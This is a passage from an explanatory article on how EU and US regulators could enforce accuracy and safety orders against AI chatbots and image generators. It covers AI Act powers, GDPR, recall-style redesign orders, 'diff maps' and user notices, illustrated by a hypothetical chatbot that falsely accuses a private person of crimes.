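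National authorities still supervise the rest, including apps such as NOVA AI that run on other companies' models, and systems that police forces or banks provide. They can order corrective action and have a system withdrawn or recalled. If a national authority suspects that a chatbot under the AI Office's supervision is breaking the rules, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office then has four months to say whether it will.

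The AI Office's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They match much of the model order. The AI Office can demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, make the company keep records, appoint outside experts and auditors, and recover its costs from a company that breaks the rules. It can order necessary measures by a deadline and impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum could be about €1.4 million a day, fourteen times the Amsterdam penalty. The AI Office must publish its decisions, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to publish test results.

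The AI Office can also accept commitments, as AGCM did with DeepSeek. But if it considers them unable to ensure effective compliance, it must reject them and give reasons. In a case about a system's behaviour, a promise to reduce errors "on average", with no metric, would be hard to defend under that rule.

It is hard to find a rule that the chatbot has broken. The AI Act deals with poor accuracy mainly through its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, credit or insurance. The amendments postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The accuracy rules would probably apply if a recruiter's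 screening software described Brandt as a convict in 2028, but they don't cover a general chatbot that tells his neighbour the same thing.

The GDPR is still the better legal basis for the case of the neighbour's chatbot, because its accuracy principle covers false personal data. A data protection authority can tell a company how and by when to comply, so it could impose most of the model order's terms. Its enforcement tools are weaker, however, because the GDPR itself has no daily penalty payments, though some countries' laws provide them.

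Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator breaks the ban if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the images. This standard covers behaviour but sets no numerical limit. The AI Office could set one in an order and add a test for determined misuse, since the preamble expects companies to anticipate foreseeable attempts to get around their safeguards. The preamble also allows for legitimate testing with child abuse material where national law permits it, which may ease the problem that X and xAI described in Amsterdam.

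The AI Office will need people who can design such tests. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the Commission will give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, but the regulation leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

### What American agencies would need

An American agency could put the model order into a settlement today if the company agreed. Its power to impose the order on a company that refuses is less certain, so Cohen and colleagues want Congress to give agencies express power to order redesign. They base this proposal on product safety law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a manufacturer to repair a dangerous product, replace it or refund customers, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to remedy a defect.

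A recall of the chatbot might begin with the company proposing to add web search and fine-tune the model. The agency could reject the plan if the tester's results were poor, and if the company offered nothing better, it could take the chatbot off the market. This partly answers the objection that regulators lack the skill to redesign AI, because the company does the engineering and the agency only judges whether the result is good enough. That judgment is still harder for a chatbot than for a repaired brake. A manufacturer can show that the brake no longer fails, but a chatbot has to be tested on a sample of its answers against a threshold for acceptable performance.

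The paper also proposes that all but the smallest companies keep "diff maps", which document how their policies become code. The name comes from a programmer's tool that lists the differences between two files. Suppose the chatbot company has a policy to "never accuse private people of crimes without a source". The map might show that a product team turned this into a list of forty blocked names on the website, and that nobody applied it to the interface for developers. An investigator could use the map to find this gap in an afternoon. Cohen and colleagues admit that the maps would often be expensive and that some companies would treat them as a formality. They would therefore make an incomplete or inaccurate map a violation in itself.

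Such a map would be better at explaining a failure than at predicting one. Engineers write filters and instructions but not a model's weights, so a company could document every decision correctly and still not know what the chatbot will say about Brandt. Under the paper's proposal, the maps would also cover unintended behaviour, which a company can only document if it tests for it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a Digital Redesign Bureau to help agencies write and supervise redesign orders. The bureau would have no enforcement power, but its staff would help investigators decide which documents to demand, tell negotiators which changes are feasible and examine the company's proposals. The specialists mentioned in the paper are experts in interface design, who would be useful against manipulative menus. An order about false accusations would also need statisticians and people experienced in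 testing language models.

Outside monitors can fill some of that gap, but they are no guarantee. Chapman and colleagues note that the teams that supervise American police departments under court settlements, usually at the department's expense, have had uneven results. A monitor for a chatbot would at least have a simpler task, because the order would specify what to count.

In the United States, the hardest objection to answer is free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies argue that the FTC may not judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and American courts are traditionally wary of orders that restrict speech in advance. The model order is easier to defend than a general duty of accuracy because it covers only false factual claims that identifiable people committed crimes, which defamation law already restricts. Its clause on over-blocking also protects true statements.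 A judge might still object that the order penalises a company for statements no court has examined individually. A settlement largely avoids that problem because the company agrees to the terms.

The European Union's ban on intimate images is similarly narrow. The EU accepts that the ban interferes with free expression, and justifies this by limiting the ban to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Makers of general image tools only have to take reasonable and adequate precautions.

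### When is a notice enough?

A notice is enough when the reader is the one an error would hurt and can easily check the answer, as with the train times. It also suits cases where the only offence was a false claim about the product. Workado's customers needed to know that its detector was less accurate than advertised. Once they know, they can stop using it, but a student whose teacher relies on it can't make that choice.

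A notice can also serve as a temporary measure. If the company needs three months to repair the chatbot, a warning on every answer about a private person is better than nothing, as long as the order sets a date for the repair. Users should still see a warning after that, because a chatbot that meets the threshold will make some false accusations.

Authorities could require more evidence that notices work than they do now. Chapman and colleagues argue that a company offering safety settings should have to show that users can find and understand them, and that those who use them suffer less harm. Similarly, before accepting a banner, an authority could ask the company to show a few thousand users a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the banner, and count how many people check the wrong ones. If the banner makes no difference, the company would have to offer something else.
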